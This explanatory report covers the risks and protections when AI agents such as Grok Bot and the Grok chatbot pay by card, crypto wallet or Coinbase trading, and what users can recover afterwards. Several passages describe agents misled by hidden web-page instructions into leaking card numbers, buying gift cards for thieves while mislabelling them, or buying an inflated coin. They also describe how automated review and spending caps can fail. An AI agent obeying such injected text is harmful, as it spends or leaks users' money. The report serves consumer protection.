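One-time codes may protect users less than they expect. If a website emails a code, the Bot can look it up without help, either in its own inbox or in a Gmail or Outlook account that the user has connected. This is convenient when the Bot signs in to a shop for its user, but it means that an emailed code doesn't prove a human approved anything. Passkeys and approvals on another device are better in this respect because the Bot has to hand those steps to the user.

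Deleting a Bot may leave its files and browser sessions on the computer, where the user's other Bots can still find them. SpaceXSI advises users to sign out of websites and disconnect apps that they no longer need. For work that needs its own logins, Cursor suggests the stronger measure of setting up a separate Cursor user. A user set up only for shopping would have its own computer, so a Bot reading X from the main account couldn't reach the shop logins. The drawback is having to maintain a second account, and perhaps pay for it.

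### Protection that doesn't depend on a model

SpaceXSI gives each user a separate virtual machine, with its own operating-system kernel and memory, that other users can't reach. A break-in on one customer's machine therefore shouldn't expose another customer's logins. This separation doesn't help when a user's own Bot makes a mistake, because the Bot already runs inside that user's machine.

xAI presents this isolation as one of several layers of defence. According to its security page, the software marks outside content as untrusted before giving it to the model, and Auto Review then checks the Bot's actions. Below these are controls that xAI says don't depend on any model's judgement: isolation between users, approval of individual actions and a network policy that restricts which sites a Bot can reach. xAI acknowledges that the defences reduce the risk from malicious content but don't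 eliminate it.

Those controls give an individual shopper less protection than a large company. Only Enterprise customers can set a network policy, so ordinary users can't use one to limit the Bot to trusted shops. Auto Review usually determines whether a user is asked to approve an action. If the review model wrongly classifies a purchase as harmless, the user never sees an approval card. An "Ask first" rule makes an approval request more likely, but the software must still recognise the purchase.

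Most of the firmer limits on payments come from outside Grok Bot. Link won't issue a single-use card until the user approves the request, regardless of Auto Review's result. A bank may require its own identity check or decline a charge above the card's limit. Within Grok Bot, the simplest limit is to leave the card out of Vault, which SpaceXSI recommends for people who want to approve every payment.

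## How Grok prepares and sends crypto transactions

The main limits on crypto payments in the Grok chatbot also come from outside Grok, from PayBox. Grok requests a transaction, but PayBox produces the signature that moves the money.

A new user creates an account on PayBox's website, registers a passkey, creates or imports a wallet, and then adds PayBox to Grok as a connector. The wallet works on Solana, Ethereum and several Ethereum-compatible networks, but not on Bitcoin. Users can transfer in crypto they already own or buy some with a card after a one-time identity check. MoonPay (2026) said when it launched PayBox on 29 July that PayBox could also pay shops by card, but MoonPay's undated help page, *PayBox*, lists payment cards as a future release.

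### From a chat message to the blockchain

Suppose a user types "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL", one of the requests MoonPay suggested when it brought PayBox to Grok. PYUSD is PayPal's dollar stablecoin, and SOL is Solana's coin, whose price varies.

Grok first turns the sentence into a transaction, a set of instructions that a blockchain's computers can carry out. The transaction identifies the paying wallet, the amounts and the smart contract to use, which is a program stored on the blockchain. In a swap, the contract takes one token and pays out another. MoonPay doesn't specify how much of the transaction the language model writes and how much PayBox's ordinary software fills in. The less the model writes the better, because a Solana address can be 44 characters long and a single wrong character makes the address wrong.

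PayBox then checks the request against the user's settings for that assistant. According to MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox*, these settings, called a grant, cover which wallets, networks and contracts the assistant can use, what it can do with the wallets, and how much it can spend. Depending on the grant, PayBox either carries out the request immediately or holds it for the user.

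If PayBox holds the request, the user gets a notification, reviews the details and approves or denies it with a passkey. Nothing happens if the user doesn't respond before the request expires. Each approval covers one exact operation, so Grok has to ask again if it changes the amount, destination or contract. This is stricter than Link, which lets an agent update a request that the user has already approved.

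After approval, PayBox signs the transaction. A digital signature is a number computed from the transaction and the wallet's private key, which is a very large secret number. Anyone can check the signature without learning the key, and changing any digit of the transaction makes the signature invalid. PayBox then broadcasts the signed transaction to the network, whose computers check the signature and the balance, run the swap and record the result. Grok receives a transaction hash, a reference that anyone can look up on the public ledger. The transaction also appears in PayBox's log, and the user receives an email.

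A swap can also fail because the wallet lacks the coin needed for the network fee. Solana charges this fee in SOL, so a user with only PYUSD can't pay for a first swap. MoonPay advises users to keep a small amount of the network's own coin in the wallet.

### How PayBox splits the key

Anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend everything in the wallet. To reduce this risk, PayBox uses threshold cryptography, in which separate computers each hold a piece of the key and have to work together to sign a transaction.

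One stolen piece of the key is useless on its own. Suppose, for example, that the key is the digit 7. One computer holds a 4, another holds a 3, and the key is the last digit of their sum. A thief who copies the 4 learns nothing about the key, because the other piece could be any digit, so the key could be too. A real key has up to 78 digits, and the computers can sign a transaction without adding the pieces together. Each uses its own piece to do part of the calculation, and the partial results combine into one ordinary signature.

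MoonPay keeps the pieces in secure enclaves, sealed parts of a processor whose memory other software on the machine can't read. The technology comes from Sodot, which MoonPay bought earlier in 2026. MoonPay concludes that neither it nor the AI can sign alone. It doesn't specify in its articles how many pieces there are, how many are needed to sign or who operates each enclave. Those details affect how much users still have to trust MoonPay, because pieces controlled by one company protect less well against that company than pieces spread among several.

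MoonPay's *How AI agents actually pay for things* also states that no complete key exists anywhere, but that can't be true for every user, because PayBox lets users export their full private key. A thief who finds an exported key can spend the money without a passkey and ignore PayBox's limits. An imported wallet has a similar weakness if the app it came from still holds the key.

The split also doesn't stop a bad transaction that goes through the normal procedure. If Grok chooses the wrong token and the user approves the transaction, the enclaves will sign it, because the split protects the key from theft but doesn't check whether a payment is a good idea.

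PayBox handles wallet keys differently from passwords and other "secrets", which it gives to the assistant in full under rules the user sets. If a user saved another wallet's recovery phrase as a secret and gave Grok access to it, the model could read everything needed to empty that wallet.

### Whether Grok needs a passkey every time

MoonPay's announcement for Grok presents passkey approval as a normal step before any payment. But the same announcement mentions "limits the user defines", and PayBox has a setting that lets an AI act alone within such limits. At the July launch, MoonPay called the two settings Always Ask and Autonomous. Its help pages now list three:

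- "Always approve" holds every operation for the user.
- "Approve above limit" lets small operations run and holds larger ones, along with anything outside the scope that the user has defined.
- "Autonomous within policy" lets the assistant act without individual approvals, inside limits that the user has set.

The Paypers' report on the Grok launch said users there can choose either the always-ask or the autonomous setting. Users therefore probably approve each Grok transaction with a passkey only if they have chosen or kept the always-ask setting. MoonPay calls approval of every transaction "the sensible default" for products of this kind in general, but it hasn't documented which setting a new Grok connection starts with, so users should check the PayBox dashboard before putting money in the wallet.

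In the autonomous setting, the passkey protects the rules instead of the individual payments. Changing a limit requires a new passkey approval, so someone who takes over the conversation can't raise it. But they can still request payments within the limits, which go through without further approval. MoonPay acknowledges that this setting "is only as safe as the caps you set on it". Its assurance that an attacker with access to a user's chat could request transactions but couldn't approve them applies only when PayBox would ask for approval.

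*MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example of limiting purchases to under $100. If that limit applies to each transaction, a misled assistant could send $95 twenty times and lose $1,900 without reaching it. A daily limit of $100 would stop the second payment. MoonPay's help pages mention spend limits but don't specify the period they cover. They list merchants, networks and contracts as things a user can restrict, but not the recipient addresses of ordinary transfers. Until MoonPay documents more, the most dependable cap on autonomous spending is the amount of money in the wallet.

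It is also unclear how widely a setting applies. MoonPay's launch post describes permissions as set for each wallet or card, whereas its help pages describe the approval mode as set for each assistant. A user who has connected the same wallet to both Grok and Claude should check that loosening the rules for one hasn't loosened them for the other.

### Why a confirmed transfer is final

When a card payment goes wrong, the bank that issued the card can put the money back because it keeps the account. A blockchain has no such bank. Many independent computers keep copies of the ledger, and they all accept a transfer from an address only if it has a valid signature from that address's key. Once $100 has reached a stranger's address, only the stranger can sign a transaction returning it. MoonPay's support team can freeze a PayBox account to stop further losses, but it can't reverse the transfer.

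The people who run the network's computers can't recall the transfer either. In theory they could all agree to rewrite the ledger, as Ethereum's operators did in 2016 after a theft of more than $50 million, but they won't do that for an ordinary customer. A few stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address, but freezing doesn't return them to the sender.

MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* puts the point of no return slightly earlier, warning that transactions "can't be reversed once broadcast". A broadcast transaction can still fail, and on Ethereum a sender can sometimes replace one that is still pending. But confirmation often takes only seconds, so the user's last reliable chance to stop a payment is still before the transaction is signed.

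Finality matters more because it is hard to see who will receive the money. Software can generate a new address instantly, and nobody checks the identity of the person creating it. A bank can warn a customer that the name on a payment doesn't match the account, but an address has no registered name to compare. Some address formats include extra characters that catch typing errors, but these can't show whether a valid address belongs to a thief.

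Thieves exploit this by creating addresses that begin and end with the same characters as one their victim already uses. They then send the victim a tiny payment so the false address appears in the wallet history. A person who copies it from there may not notice the difference, and an assistant told to "send it to the same place as last time" could make the same mistake. The user needs to compare the whole address, not just the first and last four characters, with one from a trusted source, or send a dollar first and ask the recipient whether it arrived.

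### Wrong addresses, bad trades and standing permissions

If Grok sends $100 to the wrong address, the user loses that money unless the recipient chooses to return it. The user cannot recover it by making another transaction from their own wallet.

A bad trade usually costs the user less than a transfer to the wrong address. If Grok swaps $100 of PYUSD for SOL worth only $94, the user can trade the SOL back for perhaps $93.50 after fees, losing $6.50 in total. But a bad trade costs just as much if the user can't resell the token, either because nobody will buy it or because a fraudster wrote its contract to let people buy but not sell.

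Permission given for a small trade can put much more money at risk later. On Ethereum-style networks, an exchange contract normally can't take a user's tokens without the user's permission. The permission names a contract and a maximum amount, and it lasts until the contract has used the full amount or the user cancels it. Many apps ask for an unlimited amount so that customers don't have to repeat the step. If a user gives a contract unlimited permission over PYUSD to swap $100, and later holds $5,000 of it in the same wallet, a dishonest or hacked contract could take the full $5,000 without another signature.

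PayBox's controls probably can't stop that later withdrawal, because it doesn't pass through PayBox. Disconnecting Grok or using PayBox's kill switch, which revokes every assistant's access, prevents new requests, but the old permission remains on the blockchain, and cancelling it takes a separate transaction. Some tokens also accept a signed message as permission, and PayBox can produce signed messages for an assistant. A request to sign a message may look less serious than a payment request but put more of the user's money at risk. Solana swaps don't usually leave a standing permission behind, although Solana tokens do allow one.

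Transactions with several steps can also stop halfway. PYUSD exists on both Ethereum and Solana, but a user who holds it on Ethereum and wants SOL needs a bridge, a service that takes tokens on one network and releases tokens on another. If the release stalls, the money has left the first network but hasn't arrived on the second. MoonPay acknowledges that "where is my money right now" is hard to answer for someone who never knew the route.

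### Checking a $100 swap

Suppose SOL trades at $200 and the user swaps $100 of PYUSD that is already on Solana. With no fees or slippage, the user would get 0.5 SOL. With an exchange fee of 0.3%, the user should get about 0.4985 SOL.

The price can move between approval and execution, so a swap normally includes a minimum amount the user will accept. If Grok quotes 0.4985 SOL in the chat and the user tolerates a 1% loss from that, the minimum is about 0.4935 SOL, worth $98.70. If the swap would return less, it fails, and the user keeps the PYUSD but pays a small network fee. If Grok instead sets the minimum at 0.4 SOL, the user could receive only $80 worth of SOL. The quote wouldn't prevent this, because the contract enforces only the minimum.

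According to MoonPay, a PayBox approval request for a wallet operation includes the assistant, the wallet, the destination address, and the "chain, contract, function, and value". MoonPay also promises that users see the fees. The table compares these details with what a user would need to see to catch each problem with the swap.

| Problem | Detail that would reveal it | On MoonPay's list? |
|---|---|---|
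| Grok buys a fake token named "SOL" | The unique identifier of the token the user will receive | Not listed |
| The SOL goes to someone else's wallet | The address that will receive the SOL | Partly, since the listed destination might be the exchange contract |
| The exchange contract is a fake | The contract's full address | Listed |
| The price is poor | The minimum amount of SOL, plus fees | Fees only |
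| The contract gets lasting access to tokens | The contract's address and the maximum it can take | Contract and function listed, maximum unclear |

The token's identifier matters because it is unique. Anyone can create a token and name it SOL or PYUSD, so the name on the screen doesn't prove which token it is.

MoonPay doesn't define "value," so the word may not mean the price. On Ethereum-style networks, it usually means the amount of the network's own coin that a transaction sends, which is zero when the user swaps one token for another. An approval screen could correctly show a value of zero for a transaction that spends $100 of PYUSD. PayBox's screen may be more helpful than the list suggests, but a user should look for the minimum amount and the receiving address and deny the request if either is missing.

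The same list works much better for a simple payment. If a user asks Grok to send $100 of PYUSD to a friend, the network, token, amount and destination address are nearly everything that matters. With a swap, more of the consequences are hidden in the contract call, and people often sign transactions they can't read.

If the AI has been misled, its explanation may be wrong in the same way as the transaction, as with a Link request. It is therefore safer to look up the price of SOL separately and get the token's identifier from its issuer's website.

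### Trading through a Coinbase account

Grok can also trade through Coinbase, which doesn't require a blockchain signature for each trade. The exchange holds the customer's crypto and updates its own records after each trade, so an agent needs Coinbase's permission instead of a key. Coinbase documents this method for both the Grok chatbot and Grok Bot. A connection made in the chatbot should also appear in Grok Bot, where all of the user's Bots share it like any other connected app.

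With permission to trade, an agent can trade US stocks and more than 900 crypto pairs. If the customer is eligible, it can also trade futures, which are contracts that can multiply both gains and losses. The same permission lets it move money between the customer's own portfolios, which are held separately within one Coinbase account. A customer who only wants information can give the agent read-only access.

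Agents can't withdraw crypto or cash to an outside address or bank account through this connection, because Coinbase provides no tool for it. They can, however, pay approved data companies up to 5 USDC (about $5) at a time through x402, a system in which a website replies to a request with a price and the agent's software pays it. These payments are irreversible, and Coinbase warns that it doesn't enforce a research budget given to an agent. An agent could therefore spend about $500 in a hundred payments, unless another account control stopped it.

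The ban on withdrawals prevents the simplest kind of theft, but an agent can still lose money by trading. A thief who owned a rarely traded coin could use hidden instructions to get agents to buy it at an inflated price, then sell their own coins while demand was high. The ban also applies only to Coinbase's agent tools. As with a bank's website, signing in to Coinbase's ordinary site on Grok Bot's cloud computer may let the Bot reach the withdrawal form. Coinbase may well require another identity check at that point, but it is safer to stay signed out of the site on that computer.

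When Coinbase launched the service in June, it promised rules on trade size and spending "soon". On 11 November, PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported new controls, which Bulusu's *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (2026) described the next day as trading limits and product permissions. Customers can now cap the value of each order and the total value of all orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase applies the caps on its own servers, so neither a prompt nor the agent can change them.

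Suppose a customer sets limits of $200 per order and $500 per day. If the agent places three $150 orders and tries a fourth, Coinbase refuses it because the total would reach $600, and tells the agent that $50 remains. Setting a limit of zero pauses all the agent's orders. If the customer sets no limits, Coinbase doesn't cap orders.

The limits don't apply when an agent closes a position, converts one currency into another or moves money between portfolios. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order can cost more than the estimate. The limits also cap the size of orders, not losses, so a coin bought for $200 can still fall to $20.

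Coinbase describes its own order confirmation cards only for the official ChatGPT plugin. An agent connected to Coinbase can usually preview an order, but the preview protects the user only if the agent requests it and waits for the user's answer. Grok Bot's Auto Review may also stop an order, since it examines calls to connected apps. Coinbase's published order tests cover Claude and ChatGPT but not Grok, even though Daodu reports that Grok leads agent trading on Coinbase. In those tests, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Coinbase warns that weaker models may order the wrong product, such as one priced in dollars when the user wanted one priced in USDC.

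The firmest limit is a separate portfolio that contains only what the customer is willing to risk. An agent restricted to a $300 portfolio can't spend the $20,000 in another one, whatever its order limits are. This also prevents it from trading US futures, which Coinbase offers only in the default portfolio. Coinbase advises customers to set up the separate portfolio before connecting an agent, but instructs agents to explain the option only if the user asks about limiting access or about portfolios, adding, "Don't bring this up otherwise." A customer who lets Grok handle the setup may have to raise the subject first.

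## What users can recover after a bad card or crypto payment

Limits on an agent cap the loss from a bad payment, but they don't recover the money. In the United States, a user's chance of getting it back depends mainly on how the agent paid. Users have the strongest legal rights when the agent pays by credit card, weaker rights with a debit card, and almost none with a crypto transfer. Under the contracts for Grok Bot and Link, the user bears most of the remaining loss, although Elon Musk has twice publicly promised that his company would cover it.

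### How a chargeback works

Suppose a shop charges $180 to a user's credit card for headphones and never sends them. The user asks the shop for a refund, gets no reply and contacts the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The issuer usually credits the $180 temporarily and files a dispute through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, with a code for the type of complaint. The shop's bank then takes the money back from the shop.

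The shop can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as a courier's proof of delivery. If the issuer finds the evidence persuasive, it removes the credit and the user owes $180 again. If the issuer and the shop's bank still disagree, the card network can decide the case. Network rules typically allow about 120 days to start such a dispute.

The type of complaint determines which evidence matters. In a fraud dispute, the issuer checks whether the cardholder authorised the payment, so a record of a passkey approval could help the shop. In a non-delivery dispute, the issuer checks whether the goods arrived, so a user can win without anyone deciding whether an AI agent had authority to pay.

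Chargebacks follow the card networks' private rules. Federal law separately determines what a bank owes its customer, even if the bank can't recover the money from the shop.

### Credit cards and debit cards in US law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, is responsible for Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic payments from bank accounts.

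| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank account (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Most a user can owe for unauthorised use | $50 | $50 if the user reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 after that. There is no cap on later transfers that the user could have prevented by reporting within 60 days of the statement |
| Deadline for disputing an error | 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing it | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it |
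| Time the bank has to decide | Two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days | 10 business days, or up to 45 days (90 for card purchases) if it credits the account in the meantime |
| Does the law treat non-delivery as an error? | Yes | No |

The $50 limit on cardholders' liability for unauthorized credit card charges rarely matters online. According to the official commentary on Regulation Z, cardholders owe nothing if a thief orders online using only the card number and other details from the card, because the issuer has no way to check who is using it. The big card networks also promise zero liability for most fraud.

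Reporting a theft late costs much more with a debit card than with a credit card. Suppose a thief steals a debit card and spends $400 in the two business days after the owner notices the theft, then another $600 the following week. The owner owes $50 if they report the theft within those two days, but $500 if they report it after the later spending. The money has also already left the bank account, so a rent payment may bounce while the bank investigates. With a credit card, the user can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation.

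To use the billing-error procedure in Regulation Z, the user has to write to the issuer at the address it gives for such disputes. A phone call may be enough to start a chargeback, but it doesn't by itself secure the user's rights under this procedure.

Regulation Z also gives credit-card users some help when goods arrive faulty. They can raise the complaint against the card issuer and refuse to pay the balance if the purchase cost more than $50, they have tried to settle the matter with the shop, and they haven't yet paid that part of the bill. In general, the purchase must also have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of home, a rule that is hard to apply to online purchases.

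### Whether a connected agent has authority

Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that permission. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads a shop to reasonably believe that the buyer may use the card.

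Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized payment refers only to actual authority, but it excludes payments by anyone to whom the account holder gave the card or another means of access. The exclusion ends when the account holder tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

Courts have applied these ideas to people who exceeded their instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for some flights. The pilot also charged about $89,000 for charter flights that the company said the permission didn't cover. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against the company because handing over the card had made the pilot look authorised to the businesses that accepted it.

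By analogy, a user who saves a card in Vault and tells Grok Bot to spend no more than $200 has set a limit that the shop can't see. If the Bot spends $400, the bank has a good argument that the user should pay. The analogy is imperfect because the pilot was a person and the Bot is software. But treating the Bot as a tool would probably weaken the user's position, since a payment made with the user's tool looks like the user's payment.

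The user has a stronger case if an outsider took control. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the Bot to type the card number into a thief's form, and the thief then buys things with it. The thief has no authority to use the card, and the user gets no benefit. CFPB staff guidance on Regulation E from 2021 covers a similar case. It treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing account details and then uses them to take money.

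It is less clear what should happen if the hidden text causes the Bot itself to buy a $200 gift card and email the code to the thief. The user can argue that the thief made the payment through the Bot. The bank can answer that the user chose the Bot, gave it the card and let it read strangers' web pages. If the user also approved the purchase with a passkey, the user's argument is even harder to make, even if the Bot had described the gift card as a phone case.

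Stripe's contract defines authorisation in Stripe's favour, as far as a contract can. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in the version effective from 20 October, treat connecting an agent to Link as authorisation for the agent's transactions, "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". This includes payments that result from bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions. The only exception is transactions caused by Link's own technical failure or error. The terms also classify the agent as an "electronic agent", a category in state laws under which software can make binding contracts that no human has reviewed.

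That clause governs the user's relationship with Stripe, so it doesn't directly decide what the user's bank owes. The federal law behind Regulation E also bars consumers from signing away the rights it gives them. A bank could still cite the clause as evidence that the user gave the agent authority. A user who disputes an agent's payment as unauthorised should therefore explain what the agent was allowed to do and how the payment went beyond that, ideally with screenshots of the instructions.

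### Signed records of what the buyer agreed to

Much of this uncertainty comes from poor records. Neither the shop nor the bank normally knows what the user told the agent. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a proposal for recording these instructions in cryptographically signed digital documents called "mandates".

If the user is present at checkout, they sign a mandate listing the items and the price. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs a mandate in advance with conditions, such as this year's headphones for at most $200. Changing either mandate later would invalidate its signature. In a dispute, the bank could compare the mandate with the order instead of relying on the user's memory or the agent's account of the chat.

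A signed record would not always favour the user. If a user approves a basket containing last year's headphones without reading the model number, the signature helps the shop. It proves that the user approved the text, but not that they understood it. A signed record would help the user most when an agent departed from clear instructions, which is also when current records are weakest. Card networks are also interested in records. In its programme for agent purchases, Visa planned to collect information about what the buyer had asked for, partly to help with disputes.

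Link's records prove less than a signed basket would, because Stripe defines a spend request as an amount. A user's passkey approval therefore doesn't show which product model they agreed to buy, even if the request named one.

### Four kinds of bad payment

**The Bot buys the wrong item.** The user usually has to rely on the shop's return policy, because the shop delivered what the Bot ordered and there is no billing error. If the shop takes back $180 headphones but keeps a 10% restocking fee ($18), and return postage costs $15, the user recovers $147, or about 82%. If the sale was final, the user may recover nothing. Reporting the purchase as fraud would be inaccurate because the user did ask the Bot to buy something similar, and the shop could defeat the claim by showing that the order went to the user's own address.

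**The goods never arrive.** This is the best-protected case for a credit-card user, who can dispute the charge as a billing error even after approving the purchase. A debit-card user doesn't have the same legal right but can usually ask the bank for a chargeback under the card network's rules. Either user may lose the dispute if the Bot gave the shop an old address, because the shop can prove it delivered the goods to the address on the order.

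**The user approves a payment to a fraudster.** If a fake shop takes a card payment and sends nothing, the user can dispute it as non-delivery, even after approving the payment. Card network rules also usually cover a shop that sends a cheap trinket instead of headphones. The user has much less protection after approving a bank transfer, because Regulation E covers unauthorised transfers, and a transfer that a deceived customer makes generally counts as authorised. Gift card purchases are hard to dispute even when made with a credit card, because the shop delivered the gift card it sold.

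If the Bot charges a Vault card without asking, the outcome depends on what the user had allowed. If the user told the Bot to reorder printer ink, the payment for the ink was authorised even though no approval card appeared. If the Bot bought a laptop nobody had asked for, the user can argue that it had no actual authority, and an "Ask first" rule for purchases would be good evidence. The bank could reply that saving the card gave the Bot apparent authority or, for a debit card, a means of access. A user who keeps the laptop will almost certainly lose, because keeping it is a benefit, so it is important to offer to return it straight away.

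If a thief uses a card number that leaked from Vault, the claim is much simpler because the user didn't give the thief permission and the Bot's authority isn't in question.

### Disputes over Link's single-use card

A purchase with a single-use card can involve two payments. Stripe's terms allow it to create a separate payment method to pay the shop and then charge the user's own card to reimburse itself. That charge appears on the user's bank statement under a name such as "LNKAGNT*" followed by the shop's name. The user's bank therefore records a payment to Link, while the shop records a payment from a card that the bank didn't issue.

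A chargeback on a purchase made through Link is complicated because it would probably reach Stripe before the shop. Stripe describes its part as a separate service that lets the agent buy goods, so it could argue that it provided that service even if the shop sent nothing. But the official commentary on Regulation Z generally extends the right to dispute non-delivery to purchases made through a payment intermediary. A user should tell the card issuer that Link was the intermediary and name the shop that failed to deliver.

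When Link pays with a separate card, the user also loses the offers, benefits and rewards of the card that funds it. For example, a credit card's extended warranty may not cover the Bot's purchase.

According to Link's FAQ, Link handles charging errors, the shop handles delivery problems, and the agent's platform handles bad choices by the agent. If the shop hasn't replied after 48 hours, the user can ask Link to review the case. If the shop sends a refund to the single-use card, Link has to pass the money on to the user's own card or account. The user should keep the shop's refund confirmation in case the money doesn't arrive.

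In its help page on agent purchases, Link lists the charges it may refund if the shop won't:

- a second charge for the same purchase
- a charge that the user believes is unauthorised or fraudulent
- a charge made after the user disconnected the agent
- a charge that went through without the user's biometric approval

The user must file a claim within 120 days of the transaction, and Link pays up to $500 per transaction. Link decides case by case and aims to reply within five business days. It won't review claims that the agent chose the wrong product, shop or option.

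The list seems more generous than Stripe's terms, which exclude a connected agent's payments from Link's protection against unauthorised transactions. The two are consistent if most of the listed refunds are for failures by Link. For instance, issuing a card without the required approval would be a technical failure, for which the terms make an exception. But it is unclear whether Link would refund a charge that the user approved after hidden instructions had misled the Bot. The terms suggest it would refuse, while the help page may allow the user to claim fraud.

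Stripe's protection against unauthorised transactions, which excludes agent payments, has other limits too. The version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) dated 16 April defines an unauthorised transaction as one from a US debit card or bank account, leaving credit card payments to the card issuers. It requires users to report the transaction within 60 days, and it excludes payments by a person who was given the login details and then exceeded the permission. The October exclusion extends this to software, but the user can't sue software for the money as they could a person.

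Users can also dispute a charge through their bank, but Link won't review a transaction that the user has already disputed with a financial institution. The bank's deadline can pass before Link's. If the Bot makes a purchase on 5 January 2027 and the credit-card statement goes out on 31 January, Link would accept a refund request until 5 May, but the card issuer must receive the user's billing-error notice by 1 April. A user could contact the shop in the first week and Link in the second, and still have plenty of time to write to the bank. For a $2,000 laptop, it may be better to go straight from the shop to the bank, since Link would pay at most a quarter of the price.

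### What purchase protection adds

Link also offers free insurance on some purchases. Link's *What are purchase protections?* lists price drops, return fees, damage, theft and loss as covered. According to Link's *When does my protection start and end?*, coverage lasts 90 days from purchase or delivery, whichever comes first.

None of this insures against an agent's bad judgement. Return-fee cover could pay some or all of the $15 postage for sending back the wrong headphones in the example above, but only if the shop accepts the return. Link also has a refund guarantee, but *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists many exclusions, including refurbished and personalised goods, jewellery, professional services and anything that arrives defective.

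It is also uncertain whether Link's purchase protection covers Grok Bot purchases. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), effective from 8 September, limits cover to US residents and to eligible shops and goods, and states that paying with Link doesn't guarantee it. The terms include separate cover for purchases through Meta's Muse but don't mention Grok Bot. Two insurance companies pay the claims, and Stripe has no obligation to pay if they refuse. Link emails a confirmation when a purchase is covered, so a user without one may not be covered.

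### What SpaceXSI and Cursor accept responsibility for

Link sends complaints about a wrong choice to the agent's platform, but the platform's contract gives the user few grounds for a claim. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* (undated, online on 24 November) make the customer solely responsible for charges resulting from the Bot's actions, whether or not the customer intended, expected or authorised them. The company accepts liability only where its gross negligence or wilful misconduct (broadly, extreme carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing) directly caused the loss. An ordinary software error is unlikely to qualify.

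The same terms describe approval and automated-review controls as "aids only", and the provider isn't liable if Auto Review fails to stop a bad purchase. That clause matters most to users who save a card in Vault.

The terms also require customers to use "appropriate human review" before they allow financial transactions. Saved cards may conflict with that requirement. Reviewing the Bot's overall settings might satisfy it, but the terms don't define "appropriate." In a dispute, the company could argue that a user who let the Bot shop overnight had broken the agreement.

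These limits may apply a little differently to a leaked card number. Cursor states that they don't reduce the provider's separate obligations on handling personal data, which could include card details. A user would still need to show that the company broke one of those obligations, which is harder than showing that a thief used the card.

SpaceXSI's general consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, also cover the Grok chatbot. They make users responsible for the costs of an agent's actions and cap the company's liability at $100 or the fees the user has paid, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $120 a month for four months could therefore claim at most $480, even for a $5,000 loss. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

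A user suing over that $480 normally has to file in one of two Texas counties and can't join a class action. The deadline is one year for claims under federal law and about two years for claims under state law. According to the terms, some places don't allow such limits, so local law may give users stronger rights. If the Bot came from another developer, SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* disclaim all responsibility for its actions.

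### Musk's promise to make users whole

Musk has offered far more than these contracts do. On 26 August, an X user was considering connecting Grok Bot to a bank account so it could pay bills and move money. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User* (2026) quotes Musk's reply: "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole." The article contrasts this with the $100 limit in the company's terms.

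Musk repeated the offer on 15 October, replying to a user who had sent the Bot a photo of a credit card and let it book a flight. Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk promised that SpaceX would compensate users if the Bot "makes a mistake with a purchase or leaks your card". He added that this had "never happened yet".

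The promise doesn't appear in the Grok Bot terms or the consumer terms. SpaceXSI updated the consumer terms 12 days after the October post and could have added the promise then. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) reports that SpaceX had been asked about the promise but had not confirmed it. Jornal 24 Horas found no reports of anyone receiving compensation, and no explanation of whether the promise had an upper limit or covered money stolen after a leak.

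A doubled order is plainly "a mistake with a purchase", but those gaps make it harder to classify a payment to a fake shop that also fooled the user. A swap that the Grok chatbot prepared through PayBox is also harder to classify, because the post refers to Grok Bot.

It is unclear whether a court would enforce the promise. Courts sometimes enforce a clear promise that someone has reasonably relied on, and a user who connected a bank account because of Musk's post could make that argument. But the consumer terms exclude statements made between users and the company's "employees or representatives". The user might reply that a public post to millions of people isn't that kind of private statement, and the company would probably point to the published liability cap. In addition, the user's contract is with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, while the promise in the October post was made on behalf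 of SpaceX.

The company may well honour the promise anyway, because refusing a $180 claim after such a public commitment would look bad. A user who loses money should save a copy of the post and write to support, but should also file a bank dispute before the deadline. Choosing a riskier payment method because of the post would be unwise.

### Getting crypto back

A confirmed crypto transfer has no chargeback, even if the user bought the crypto with a credit card. If a user pays MoonPay $300 by card and the tokens arrive in the user's wallet, MoonPay has delivered what it sold, so the card issuer has no reason to refund the purchase if Grok later sends the tokens to a thief.

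The victim's best hope of recovering stolen crypto is that the thief moves it through a company that can freeze it. An exchange can freeze a customer's account if stolen crypto arrives there. It needs the transaction hash to find the deposit, and will usually want a police report or a court order before it returns anything. The issuers of PYUSD and USDC can also freeze tokens, but a thief can swap a stablecoin for SOL within minutes, and SOL has no issuer that can freeze it. Victims sometimes get money back, as happened after a theft in May 2026, but no rule entitles them to it.

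Users need to act faster after a bad crypto transfer than after a bad card payment. They should contact the stablecoin's issuer, the police and, if the public ledger shows one, the receiving exchange on the same day they notice the transfer. Fraudsters also look for people who have lost crypto and offer to recover it for an upfront fee, so anyone who promises a reversal is probably running a second scam.

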